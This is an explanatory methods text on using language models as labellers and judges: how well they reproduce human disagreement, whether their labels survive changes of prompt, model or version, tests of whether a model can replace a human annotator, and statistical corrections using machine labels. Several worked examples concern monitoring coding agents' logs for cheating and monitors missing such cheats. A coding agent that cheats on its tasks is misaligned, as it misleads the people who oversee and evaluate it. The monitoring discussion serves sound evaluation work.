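A judge can match every majority label and still misrepresent how much people disagree. If 60% of people consider each of 100 replies harmful and the judge gives "harmful" a probability of 95% every time, it gets all 100 majority labels right but implies that only 5% of people disagree, when 40% do.

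Classifiers trained on human labels have had some success at predicting the spread of annotators' answers. In Ivey and colleagues' politeness test, the classifiers had to predict the answers of people who had labelled none of the training data. This is a demanding test, but it required a large dataset of human ratings from the same task.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether language models could imitate particular annotators. They used two datasets, including the one Chew and colleagues used. They first confirmed that the four annotators of that shared dataset had persistent habits. A classifier could identify which of the four had written a single label and explanation about 57% of the time, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50. Some of these habits were matters of writing style, such as the length of the explanations,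 so the result doesn't prove that the four understood the sentences differently.

Chen and colleagues then asked two small open models to label new items as each of the four annotators would. Giving the models 50 of the annotator's past answers, a written profile of the annotator, or both produced weak and unstable imitations. Further training on the annotator's own labels and explanations worked better, and contrasting those labels and explanations with other people's answers to the same items made the imitations more recognisable still. Much stronger models might need less help. But the test covers only people whose past answers are available, and imitating them is easier than predicting how a new population would divide.

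When one judge is asked the same question many times, the variation in its answers resembles one person's inconsistency more than disagreement within a population, so the answers are a doubtful substitute for a crowd's. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common one. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found judges whose ratings were, at worst, almost arbitrary from one run to the next.

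The amount of variation also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If a judge that gives one-word answers says "harmful" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will say it 69% of the time at 0.5 and every time at 0. The number of people who object to a reply doesn't depend on temperature. A developer could adjust the temperature until the spread matched human answers on one set of items, but would have no reason to expect a match on others.

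Repeated answers from a model judge can match how people split on each item and still misrepresent how individuals answer across items. Suppose 60% of people call every crude joke harmful and 40% never do. Given two crude jokes, a judge that independently says "harmful" 60% of the time will call both harmful in 36% of runs, neither in 16%, and exactly one in 48%. It gets the soft label right for each joke, but nearly half of its simulated people give a pair of answers that no real person would give. A project couldn't use these answers to study groups, or to train a model for people who dislike crude jokes, because the simulated people don't have consistent views.

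Using several models adds some variety, but less than you might expect from their number, because models share many of their errors, as Kohli found. Telling one model to answer as a nurse, a pensioner or a conservative links its answers across items, but Chen and colleagues caution that such descriptions often have little connection to how real annotators label and can reduce people to stereotypes.

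Before using a model's spread of answers, a project should test it on new items that many people have labelled. It can split those people at random into two halves and measure how far the halves' soft labels are from each other and how far the model's answers are from each half. The model should be about as close to each half as the halves are to each other. It should also do clearly better than a baseline that assigns every item the average split, because on a uniformly divisive set a model could pass the first test without recognising which items divide people. If the labels will represent particular groups, the project has to repeat the test within each group, with enough of its members labelling every item.

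## Checking that machine labels survive a change of prompt, model or version

Anyone who relabels a dataset a year from now may have to use a different model and will probably word the prompt differently. If those changes would alter many labels, the original labels depended on choices that nobody had a strong reason to make.

Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that an annotator gives the same labels a second time. Running the same prompt again tests this for a model. Reproducibility means that different annotators working separately from the same instructions give the same labels. The nearest equivalent tests for machine labels are rewording the prompt and switching to another model. Accuracy means that the labels match a standard, usually the reference set.

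Stability is the weakest of the three, because an annotator can make the same mistake consistently. Rewording the prompt is a harder test, but it doesn't add a second annotator, because the same model reads every version.

### Running the same prompt again

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and at a temperature of 0 it should always choose the most likely one. If a model used as a judge gives "harmful" a probability of 51% for one reply and 99% for another, it will label both harmful every time. The repeated labels therefore don't show that the first decision was close, and a slight rewording of the prompt could reverse it.

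Lowering the temperature can also bias an estimate, according to Miller (cited in *GYROval*, 2026). At 0, a judge that leans only slightly towards "harmful" on many borderline replies will label them all harmful, which can distort the measured rate.

Hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *GYROval* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of a large model at this setting. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process each request in a batch with other users' requests, and that the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that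 the remaining variation at temperature 0 affects only items on which the model is nearly undecided, and that some reasoning models don't accept the setting.

Stable labels can still be poor. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, three runs of the model Gemma 4 on political advertisements had nearly identical but mediocre F1 scores of 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514.

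Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers from models that were asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the questions, and for 48% of those questions that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. These are older models, and many labelling tasks are easier. But Ding also found that part of the consistency came from the position of the options, and the same effect could occur with any prompt that lists labels in a fixed order.

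### Why agreement between models proves little

Switching to another model is a better test, but models share many of their errors. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ models is worth from the average correlation $\phi$ between their errors:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

Kohli's nine models have an average correlation of 0.39, and at that level even an unlimited number of similar models would count as no more than 2.6 independent votes.

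Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Correlations between forecasting errors overstate the problem, though, because every sensible forecaster is wrong when an unlikely event happens.

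Checking against a different kind of model can be more informative. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* compared five generative set-ups with RoBERTa, an older type of model that learns a task from hand-labelled examples. All five mislabelled the same 298 tweets in a dataset on incivility, but RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly. Some of that advantage may come from learning the human annotators' habits, since RoBERTa was trained and scored on labels from the same human-labelled set.

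Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because, when the codebook allows only one answer, it shows that at least one model is wrong.

### Prompt stability scores

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent a model's labels are across repeated runs of one prompt and across different versions of it. The researcher writes instructions and a separate line that fixes the output format. The model labels the same items 30 times with this prompt. Barrie and colleagues treat each run as an annotator and calculate alpha across the runs. They recalculate alpha after every run to see when it settles, and compare each run with the one before.

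A second model then paraphrases the instructions but not the format line. This second model's temperature controls how far the paraphrases stray. Low temperatures produce rewordings like those another researcher might choose, while high ones produce garbled instructions as a stress test. Barrie and colleagues used 25 temperatures, with ten versions of the prompt at each. The labelling model applies every version to the same items, and alpha is calculated across the versions at each temperature.

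Finally, the software calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling individual labels. Resampling whole items would better reflect the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items.

Barrie and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 12 tasks with up to 500 texts each. For most tasks, the labels were stable when the prompt stayed the same. But with even fairly mild rewording, agreement on several tasks, including the tone of news articles and attitudes to Donald Trump, fell below 0.8 or varied widely. The news result may be partly due to the original prompt, which had only "positive" and "negative" in its instructions but also included "neutral" in its format line. A paraphrase could easily change how often the model used the third label.

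Low scores had different causes. When the model sorted survey answers by the issue voters considered most important, many of its responses were in the wrong format, and removing these raised agreement sharply. Removing badly formatted responses helped little when the model guessed people's votes from short profiles that left out their party and ideology. The newer GPT-4o mini was no more stable on the vote-guessing task, though it did better on the other weak tasks. The profiles probably contained too little information for any prompt to help.

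Barrie and colleagues suggest an alpha of 0.8 as a guide, not a strict pass mark. Labels can change in ways that matter even when alpha is above 0.8. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 replies as harmful under one prompt, and flags the same 100 plus 40 more when the prompt is reworded. Alpha is 0.81, but the estimated rate of harm has risen from 10% to 14%. A project that uses the labels to estimate a rate should therefore compare the rates as well.

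### When the best prompt depends on the model

A paraphrase test with one model can't show whether a prompt that helps that model would hurt another. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* with six open-weight models on four tasks. The models labeled speakers' approval of proposals in European Union meetings, how close climate impacts seem in European Parliament speeches, the tone of economic news, and the topics of New Zealand parliamentary speeches. Every model ran on the same hardware with the same compression and prompt templates. The researchers fixed the codebooks before they saw any results.

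A different model scored highest on each task. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68, but lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without examples. Telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its score on the climate task from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. Step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47.

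The effect of one choice depends on the others, and McLaren and colleagues found that these interactions outweighed the average effect of any single choice. Advice such as "always include examples" is therefore unreliable, and so is picking the best prompt on one model and using it with another.

The climate results are less certain than they look. Only about 11% of the 1,037 sentences mentioned environmental impacts, so the follow-up questions covered roughly 110 sentences, and the last one covered fewer than 50. The models also ran at temperatures of 0.6 to 1, which adds some random variation. Small differences could easily be noise, but a fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is hard to explain that way.

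Model size was also a poor guide to average score. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored higher on average than the 70-billion-parameter version. McLaren and colleagues later discovered that the different sizes were built on two unrelated families of models, which wasn't clear from the names in their software. A project that switches to a "smaller version" of its judge may be switching to a model from an unrelated family.

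### Separating the sources of error

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024; revised April 2026) traces errors in measured performance to the guidelines, the human reference labels, the prompt and the model. Its method, SILICON, addresses these sources in that order, because comparing models means little if the guidelines are vague or the human labels are unreliable.

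Agreement with the reference set can rise without the model becoming more accurate, because it also rises when the model and the people tend to make the same mistakes. If there are two labels, and the model and the people are each right on 90% of items with unrelated errors, they agree on 82%. A new prompt that raises agreement to 86% might have raised the model's true accuracy to 95%, or it might have left accuracy at 90% and made the model share more of the human mistakes.

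Cheng and colleagues estimated $J$ using items on which three trained annotators all agreed, and found that it was close to zero for the best model on four of six tasks. This result is reassuring about ordinary errors, but the estimate treats unanimous labels as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that the model shares with all three annotators.

Guidelines that annotators had refined over several rounds raised kappa between GPT-4o and the human labels by 0.1 to 0.5, compared with guidelines written in one go. However, the test favoured the refined guidelines because the human labellers were following them.

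Changing the model could affect kappa far more than changing the prompt did, though Cheng and colleagues compared prompts on only one task. When they tried six prompts on four models to classify business proposals, GPT-4o's kappa stayed between 0.58 and 0.61, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's varied from 0.50 to 0.62. On another task, finding where customer-service conversations broke down, kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across seven models.

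SILICON also includes a step for finding a backup when the best model for a task is available only through its developer. Researchers test whether an open-weight model matches the human labels about as often as the best model does on the same items. For every such task, Cheng and colleagues found at least one open-weight model with no statistically detectable difference in how often it matched.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because small samples can hide large differences. Suppose the original model labels 160 of 200 items correctly and the backup 148, including 32 that only the original gets right and 20 that only the backup does. The difference isn't statistically significant, yet the true loss of accuracy could be anywhere from nothing to about 13 percentage points. A project should decide beforehand how much loss it can accept, then check that the whole confidence interval stays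 within that limit. It should also compare the two models' labels directly, since equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

### Models that change or disappear

A project can't recover a hosted model once the developer withdraws it, though it can train new people to replace human annotators who leave. The model may also change while its name stays the same. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* says that OpenAI updates models with "latest" in their names without notice. It also describes work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks over several months and found enough variation to affect statistical results. Labels from a Llama model they ran on their own computers varied less than labels from human crowd workers.

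Drift can be small. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports an average standard deviation below 0.2 on a nine-point scale when a hosted Gemini model rated a sample of examples repeatedly. But even a small change can create a false trend if it comes halfway through a project. Suppose a company uses a model to label its agents' logs for cheating each month, and an update in June makes the model stricter. Cheating will appear to rise that month even if the agents behave as before. The company can detect this by relabeling the same few hundred old logs with each monthly batch and checking whether their labels change.

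The students who ran the models for Ding's study didn't log the exact versions, and Ding could not recover them, so nobody can rerun the original experiment exactly. A smaller repeat, with the model version recorded, showed the same overconfidence.

To reproduce the labels, another team needs the exact model version, the date of use and the full prompt, including any examples and system instructions. It also needs the temperature and other sampling settings, the output length limit, the number of runs and the rule for combining their results. For an open-weight model, the project should save the weights and record the compression method, software and hardware. The project should also publish the prompts it rejected, so that readers can see how many it tried before choosing one.

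Even with complete records, a project may not be able to reproduce every label, so it should also keep the model's raw outputs. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* proposes counting a repeat as successful if its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. That margin is too strict for models whose scores vary little between runs, and too loose for models whose scores vary widely, which could change a great deal and still pass. For the three Gemma runs it is only about 0.002, so a harmless change in F1 from 0.513 to 0.516 would fail. It makes more sense to base the margin on how large a change would have to be to affect how the labels are used.

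### A minimum check

No published standard sets how many variations are enough. Cheng and colleagues consider 100 to 200 documents sufficient for most comparisons, and McLaren and colleagues suggest a few hundred. A reasonable minimum is 300 items from the reference set, including at least 50 with the rarest label that matters. Even then, if the model correctly labels 80% of those 50, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

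| What changes | What to run | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The chosen prompt five times, at least once in a later week | Alpha across runs is below 0.8 |
| Wording | Five rewordings, one with the labels in a different order | Alpha is below 0.8, or a rate moves by more than half the smallest difference the project needs to detect |
| Model | Two models from other developers, at least one open-weight, with all six prompts | The conclusion changes and the reference set can't show which model is right |

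With 300 items, the check takes 22 runs and 6,600 machine labels. It tests every model with every prompt because of the interactions McLaren and colleagues found. The limits are matters of judgment and should be stricter for a benchmark's answer key than for a rough estimate. If a label is rare, the project should also look at agreement on that label before abandoning the work.

Most of these checks need no human labels, so a project that wants to detect small changes in a rate can also run the rewordings on several thousand unlabelled items. This is often affordable. Barrie and colleagues spent about $158 on 3.1 million labels, although a newer model reading long agent logs would cost far more per label.

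If the labels fail the check, the researchers should read the items whose labels changed and find out whether the cause is the output format, a vague definition, missing information or the model. They should then test any revised prompt on new items. McLaren and colleagues recommend setting these aside at the start, because someone who keeps adjusting a prompt on the same 300 items will eventually find one that works on those items but may do no better on others.

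## Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A model's labels can stay the same however the prompt is worded and still be worse than a person's. The obvious check is to measure how often the model matches the majority label in the reference set, but the result is hard to interpret because individual people don't always match the majority either.

Suppose three people label replies as harmful or safe. Each gets 20% of the replies wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority label is wrong whenever at least two of them are, which happens at the rate

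$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104.$$

Even a perfect model would match this majority label only 89.6% of the time. A model that gets 15% of replies wrong, with errors that are also independent, would match it about 78% of the time. Each of the three people makes more mistakes than that model but would match the majority label 84% of the time, because each person's own vote helps decide it.

In a real project nobody knows these error rates, so nobody knows what score would be good. Calderon and colleagues developed a test of whether a model can replace an annotator. GPT-4o passed it on a word-association task with 16 categories, although it matched the majority label on only 38% of items. Pairs of crowd workers agreed only a third of the time on that task. A small Mistral model failed the test on questions about climate news, although it matched the majority label on 66% of items. Pairs of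 people agreed 79% of the time on those questions.

A fairer test scores the model and a person against labels that neither of them supplied. In the invented example, the model now correctly comes out ahead, because it agrees with any one of the three people on 71% of replies, while any two of the people agree on 68%.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues' Alternative Annotator Test turns this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. It needs at least three people who have labelled many of the same items. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label 100 replies as harmful or safe. The researchers first leave out Ana. For each reply, they score the model by the share of Ben's and Carla's labels that it matches, and score Ana in the same way. They measure distance instead for numerical ratings, and similarity for free text.

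They then count the replies on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana does at least as well as the model, so ties count for both. When Ben and Carla disagree about a reply, the model and Ana always tie, since each matches one of them. Suppose that on 20 replies Ben and Carla agree, but the model and Ana give different labels. The model matches Ben and Carla on 8 of these, and Ana matches them on 12. The other 80 replies are ties, so the model's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%.

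The model doesn't have to match Ana exactly, because it costs less. It wins the comparison if

$$\text{model's share} > \text{person's share} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant amount. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 if the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.2 if they are experts, whose labels cost the most. If Ana is a crowd worker, the model trails by 4 points with 10 allowed, but with only 100 replies that isn't significant (p = 0.09) and the model doesn't win. If Ana is a trained student, the same labels give p = 0.008 and the model wins.

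The researchers repeat the comparison with Ben left out, then with Carla left out, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, summaries and photographs of skin lesions, with six models from the GPT-4o generation. With a plain prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed, and at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the number of datasets with a passing model to nine.

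Results for a whole dataset could hide large differences between questions. On the skin lesions, all four models that could read images passed on colour, but none passed on asymmetry or irregular borders. A project that collects several labels per item should therefore test each label separately.

The choice of margin has a large effect. With margins above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and with margins below 0.05 almost every model failed. The recommended margins are also more generous than they look. Suppose there are two labels, people get a share $h$ of items wrong, the model gets a share $e$ wrong, and all errors are independent. A person's expected lead over the model is then

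$$(1-2h)(e-h).$$

With enough items, the model passes if this is less than $\varepsilon$. If experts are wrong 5% of the time, a margin of 0.2 would let through a model that is wrong up to 27% of the time. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, the same margin would let through a coin flip. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller margin when annotators are unreliable. They also ask researchers to report agreement between the annotators, partly because a team could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators.

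A model can also pass the test by giving the most common label nearly every time. In one of the datasets, people rated how consistent a summary was with its source on a scale from 1 to 5, and they gave a 5 in 89% of cases. The Mistral model gave a 5 in 97% of cases and passed, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with people's. A model that always answered 5 would pass too, because it would nearly always do at least as well as the human annotator it was compared with. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. A project looking for rare harms or rare cheating needs this correction, since otherwise a judge that answers "safe" every time could pass.

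### Swapping one label in a panel

Many datasets cannot meet the test's requirements. Crowd workers may label only a few items each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that doesn't need the same annotators across items. It needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from anyone. All three designers of the earlier test worked on it.

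The software draws items at random from the reference set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the set. It picks three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels for each item, chosen at random, with the model's label and calculates alpha again. It repeats the whole procedure several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a given margin or does not fall at all.

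The margin grows with human disagreement. For a panel of $k$ people whose alpha is $\alpha_h$, it is

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{3}{k}\,(1-\alpha_h),$$

with $c = 0.1$ by default. The factor $3/k$ shrinks the margin for larger panels, where a single swap has less effect. With three annotators and a human alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so alpha may fall to 0.56. With a human alpha of 0.20, the margin is 0.08, and alpha may fall to 0.12.

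The model can do worse than these figures suggest, because one of the three pairs in a panel of three still consists of two people after the swap. If the model uses each label as often as people do, its alpha with a person can be lower than the human alpha by one and a half times the margin. It can be as low as 0.54 when the human alpha is 0.60, and as low as 0.08 when the human alpha is 0.20.

AltRA-Test still allows a much lower error rate than the Alternative Annotator Test, especially when people are reliable. The table shows the highest error rate at which a model could pass each test, assuming two equally common labels, independent errors and a very large reference set.

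| People's error rate | Human alpha | Limit under AltRA-Test | Limit under the Alternative Annotator Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 7% | 27% (expert margin, 0.2) |
| 10% | 0.64 | 13% | 29% (skilled margin, 0.15) |
| 20% | 0.36 | 28% | 37% (crowd margin, 0.1) |

With only 100 or 200 items, a model would need to do better than this to pass, because either test also requires statistical significance.

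Omar and colleagues checked their test in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, 98% of the models that made fewer mistakes than people passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that made more. With 100 items, 88% of the better models passed. On tasks with only two labels, only 82% of the better models passed even with 200 items, so a project that labels replies as harmful or safe should plan for a larger reference set.

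They also had one real dataset with known answers, a set of photographs that people label correctly 94% of the time on average. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least that accurate, and eight of those nine passed the test. None of the other 36 passed. This is good evidence that the test works when items have clear answers, but it doesn't show how well the test works on items without them.

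The main experiment tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every medium, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, 71 pairs (35%) passed. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, 95 (47%) passed. The second figure is probably a little high, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. In 49 of the 71 passing pairs, swapping in the model's label raised alpha, which means the model agreed with people more than another person did.

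Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the prompt. Every model passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, while none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed, although people agreed closely on loneliness (alpha = 0.90). The share of all pairs that passed varied only from 35% to 41% across the four prompting methods that Omar and colleagues used with every model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

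About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical minimum needed to pass was 111. A good model can still fail with 100 items for lack of data, so a failure at that size isn't final.

AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases across the nine datasets where both could be run. On a dataset about irony, nine of the 11 models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test, perhaps because splitting the labels by annotator left too few for each comparison. A project team should therefore choose its test and margin before seeing any results.

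### What a pass does not establish

Neither test can detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators, because shared errors count as agreement. The three hurried annotators described earlier read only the closing messages of coding agents, so they missed four of the six cheats. A model that also read only the closing messages would agree with them on every record. A model that read the full logs and caught all six cheats would disagree with them on a fifth of the records. With a few hundred records like these, the model that read only the closing messages would pass the Alternative Annotator Test, and the more accurate model would fail.

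Omar and colleagues simulated shared errors by giving people and the model the same tempting wrong answer for each item. Only 2% of the models that made more mistakes than people passed AltRA-Test. This is only limited reassurance, because the simulated people and model made mistakes on different items at random and shared only the wrong answer they tended to give. The hurried annotators all made mistakes on the same records, which is a more serious problem.

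Labels from a trusted expert can expose mistakes that a model shares with ordinary annotators but the expert doesn't make. If a chemist has labelled 100 replies about household cleaners, a project can use a version of the Alternative Annotator Test designed for a single expert. The project recruits several ordinary annotators to label the same replies, then compares the model with each of them to see which comes closer to the chemist's labels. The result still depends on whom the project recruits, since careless annotators would make almost any model look like a good replacement.

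A pass also means little when people barely agree with each other. AltRA-Test's margin is largest in that case, and a model that labels at random may do no worse than another person. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random labels never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but they passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Collecting more items would not help, because the formula for the margin implies that, with enough items, random labels would pass whenever the human alpha was below about 0.13.

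Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that level, and four of those record preferences. The fifth contains ratings of synthetic speech, with a human alpha of 0.05, and all seven audio models passed the test on it with their best prompts. Those passes show that the models are no worse than another person at a task where people's labels are close to noise. In such a case, the project should next fix the question or the codebook.

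Finally, both tests measure whether a model can replace one person, while the goal of many projects is to replace the whole panel. In the example of three people who each get 20% of replies wrong, the model with a 15% error rate would make 150 mistakes on 1,000 replies, compared with 200 for each person. But the majority label of the three people would be wrong on only 104, because they rarely make the same mistake. Replacing one person with the model would cut the panel's error rate from 10.4% to 8.8%, but replacing all three would raise it to 15%.

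The panel has this advantage only to the extent that people's errors are independent. If all three made the same mistakes, their majority label would be wrong 20% of the time and the model would be more accurate. A panel of three models has the same limitation. Three models with 15% error rates would have a combined error rate of 6.1% if their errors were independent, but Kohli's results with nine judges suggest that the actual rate would be well above that.

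A project that wants to replace a panel should therefore compare the model with a panel. It could collect labels from nine people per item, take the majority label from three of them, and check whether that label or the model's agrees more closely with the other six. This costs more than either published test, but the project needs to do it for only a few hundred items.

### When the labels should preserve disagreement

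Both tests favor a model that gives the majority label. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always does so performs at least as well as the omitted annotator on every item. The tests therefore suit a project that needs one label per item, but not a study of how people differ.

Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of AltRA-Test for studies where the labels are meant to look like those of one more ordinary person, for instance when a model plays the part of survey respondents. The model passes only if swapping in its label changes alpha by no more than the margin in either direction, so a model that is much more consistent than people fails. This makes it the wrong test for choosing the most accurate judge. When they applied the equivalence rule with the default margin, the share of better models that passed fell from 98% to 3%.

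The equivalence version also needs far more data, so a failure on a small reference set is almost no evidence that the model is worse than the human annotators. With a slightly wider margin ($c = 0.125$), a simulated model exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier equivalence test, the Statistical Turing Test, which had similar trouble. The test replaces all of one person's labels with the model's, recalculates alpha, and repeats this for each person. The margin comes from the difference in alpha between two groups of people who labelled the same items. GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings, where average alpha was 0.199 with or without the model. It failed on judging whether political statements were true, even though alpha was 0.098 among people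 and 0.100 with the model.

He and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the knowledge and reasoning that fact-checking requires, and they note that it avoided the labels at either end of the scale. The test itself may better explain the failure. The margin was a rough estimate, averaging 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030. Replacing one of 43 people also hardly affects alpha, and even random labels lowered it only to 0.090. Because a good substitute and a random one affect alpha so similarly, the test could not have shown much about the model.

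Passing an equivalence test shows that the model disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with each other, but it may disagree about different items. A model could follow the majority on every divisive joke, make random mistakes on easy ones, and still get an alpha that passes the test. Researchers who need to know which items divide people should also compare the spread of the model's answers on each item with people's soft labels.

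Sometimes groups of annotators disagree with each other. In another simulation, Omar and colleagues gave a larger and a smaller group of annotators different correct labels for the same items. Models that followed the larger group usually passed. When the larger group dominated the pool, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer mistakes than the annotators. If a tenth of annotators are deaf, a model could misjudge every joke about deafness the way the hearing annotators do and still pass.

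The group-by-group version runs AltRA-Test separately on each group's labels. It is the right choice when the labels have to work for every group, as they might for a chatbot's safety rules. On one safety dataset, four models passed when everyone's labels were pooled, but three of them failed the group-by-group version. Each group must supply at least three labels per item, on about 100 items or more, and its members must agree with each other enough for a pass to be meaningful.

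Requiring a pass in every group also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing in each of five groups has only a 59% chance of passing in all five. The project should decide in advance which groups the labels must serve, and recruit enough people from each to give a suitable model a fair chance of passing.

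## Correcting estimates that rest on machine labels

A model that fails a replacement test can still help measure how common something is if people also label a random sample of the data. The model labels everything, and the project compares its labels with the human labels on the sample to estimate the model's average error. The project then subtracts that error from the full estimate.

### Subtracting the average error

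Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its current name, although survey statisticians had long used the same estimator for a mean. Let $y$ be the human label for a reply (1 for harmful, 0 for safe) and $\hat y$ the machine label. In any collection of replies,

$$\text{mean of } y = \text{mean of } \hat y - \text{mean of } (\hat y - y).$$

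Machine labels are cheap, so a project can estimate the first term on the right almost exactly. The second term is the model's average error. Estimating it takes human labels, but a random sample is enough. With $N$ replies that only the model has labelled and $n$ randomly chosen replies that people have labelled too, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat y_j - y_j).$$

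This works even if the model is inaccurate. If it flags too many replies, it will tend to flag too many in the sample too, and the two excesses cancel on average.

Suppose a model labels 12% of 10,000 replies harmful. On another 500 replies, drawn at random from the same source, the model labels 13% harmful and people label 9% harmful. The model's rate is 4 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 replies is 12 − 4 = 8%.

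### When machine labels make the estimate less precise

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be further from the truth in any one study than the plain 9% from the human labels. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, comes from both terms:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y - y)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}{N}.$$

The difference $\hat y - y$ is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Its variance is the share of replies on which the model and people differ, minus the square of its average. If they differ on 60 of the 500 replies (40 false alarms and 20 misses), the variance is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.118 and the corrected estimate's standard error is about 1.6 points. The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of about 1.3 points, so using the machine labels makes the estimate less precise. If the model and people differ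 on only 24 replies (22 false alarms and 2 misses), the corrected estimate's standard error falls to about 1.0 points.

In this example, the correction is worthwhile only if the model and people disagree on less than about 8% of replies. This is a strict limit for a rare label. A model that labeled every reply safe would disagree with people on only 9%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid most of this loss by giving the machine labels a weight, $\lambda$:

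$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \text{people's rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{model's rate elsewhere} - \text{model's rate in the sample}).$$

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, 9 + (12 − 13) = 8%. A weight of 0 ignores the model and gives 9%. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the model's rate should be the same in the sample as elsewhere, apart from chance. The most precise weight is

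$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)},$$

which shrinks towards 0 as the machine labels become less informative about the human ones. With 60 differences, the best weight is about 0.34 and the standard error is 1.2 points, slightly better than using human labels alone. With 24 differences, the weight is about 0.67 and the standard error is 0.8.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, which is the squared correlation between human and machine labels when estimating a rate. In the example, this saves about 16% of the human labels when machine and human labels match on 88% of replies, and about 60% when they match on 95%.

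The project has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels, though, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when this added error outweighs the benefit of tuning. For data that follow a bell curve, tuning helps only if the correlation between human and machine labels is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. With 500 human labels that threshold is 0.04, which almost any useful model will exceed, but with 20 it is 0.24.

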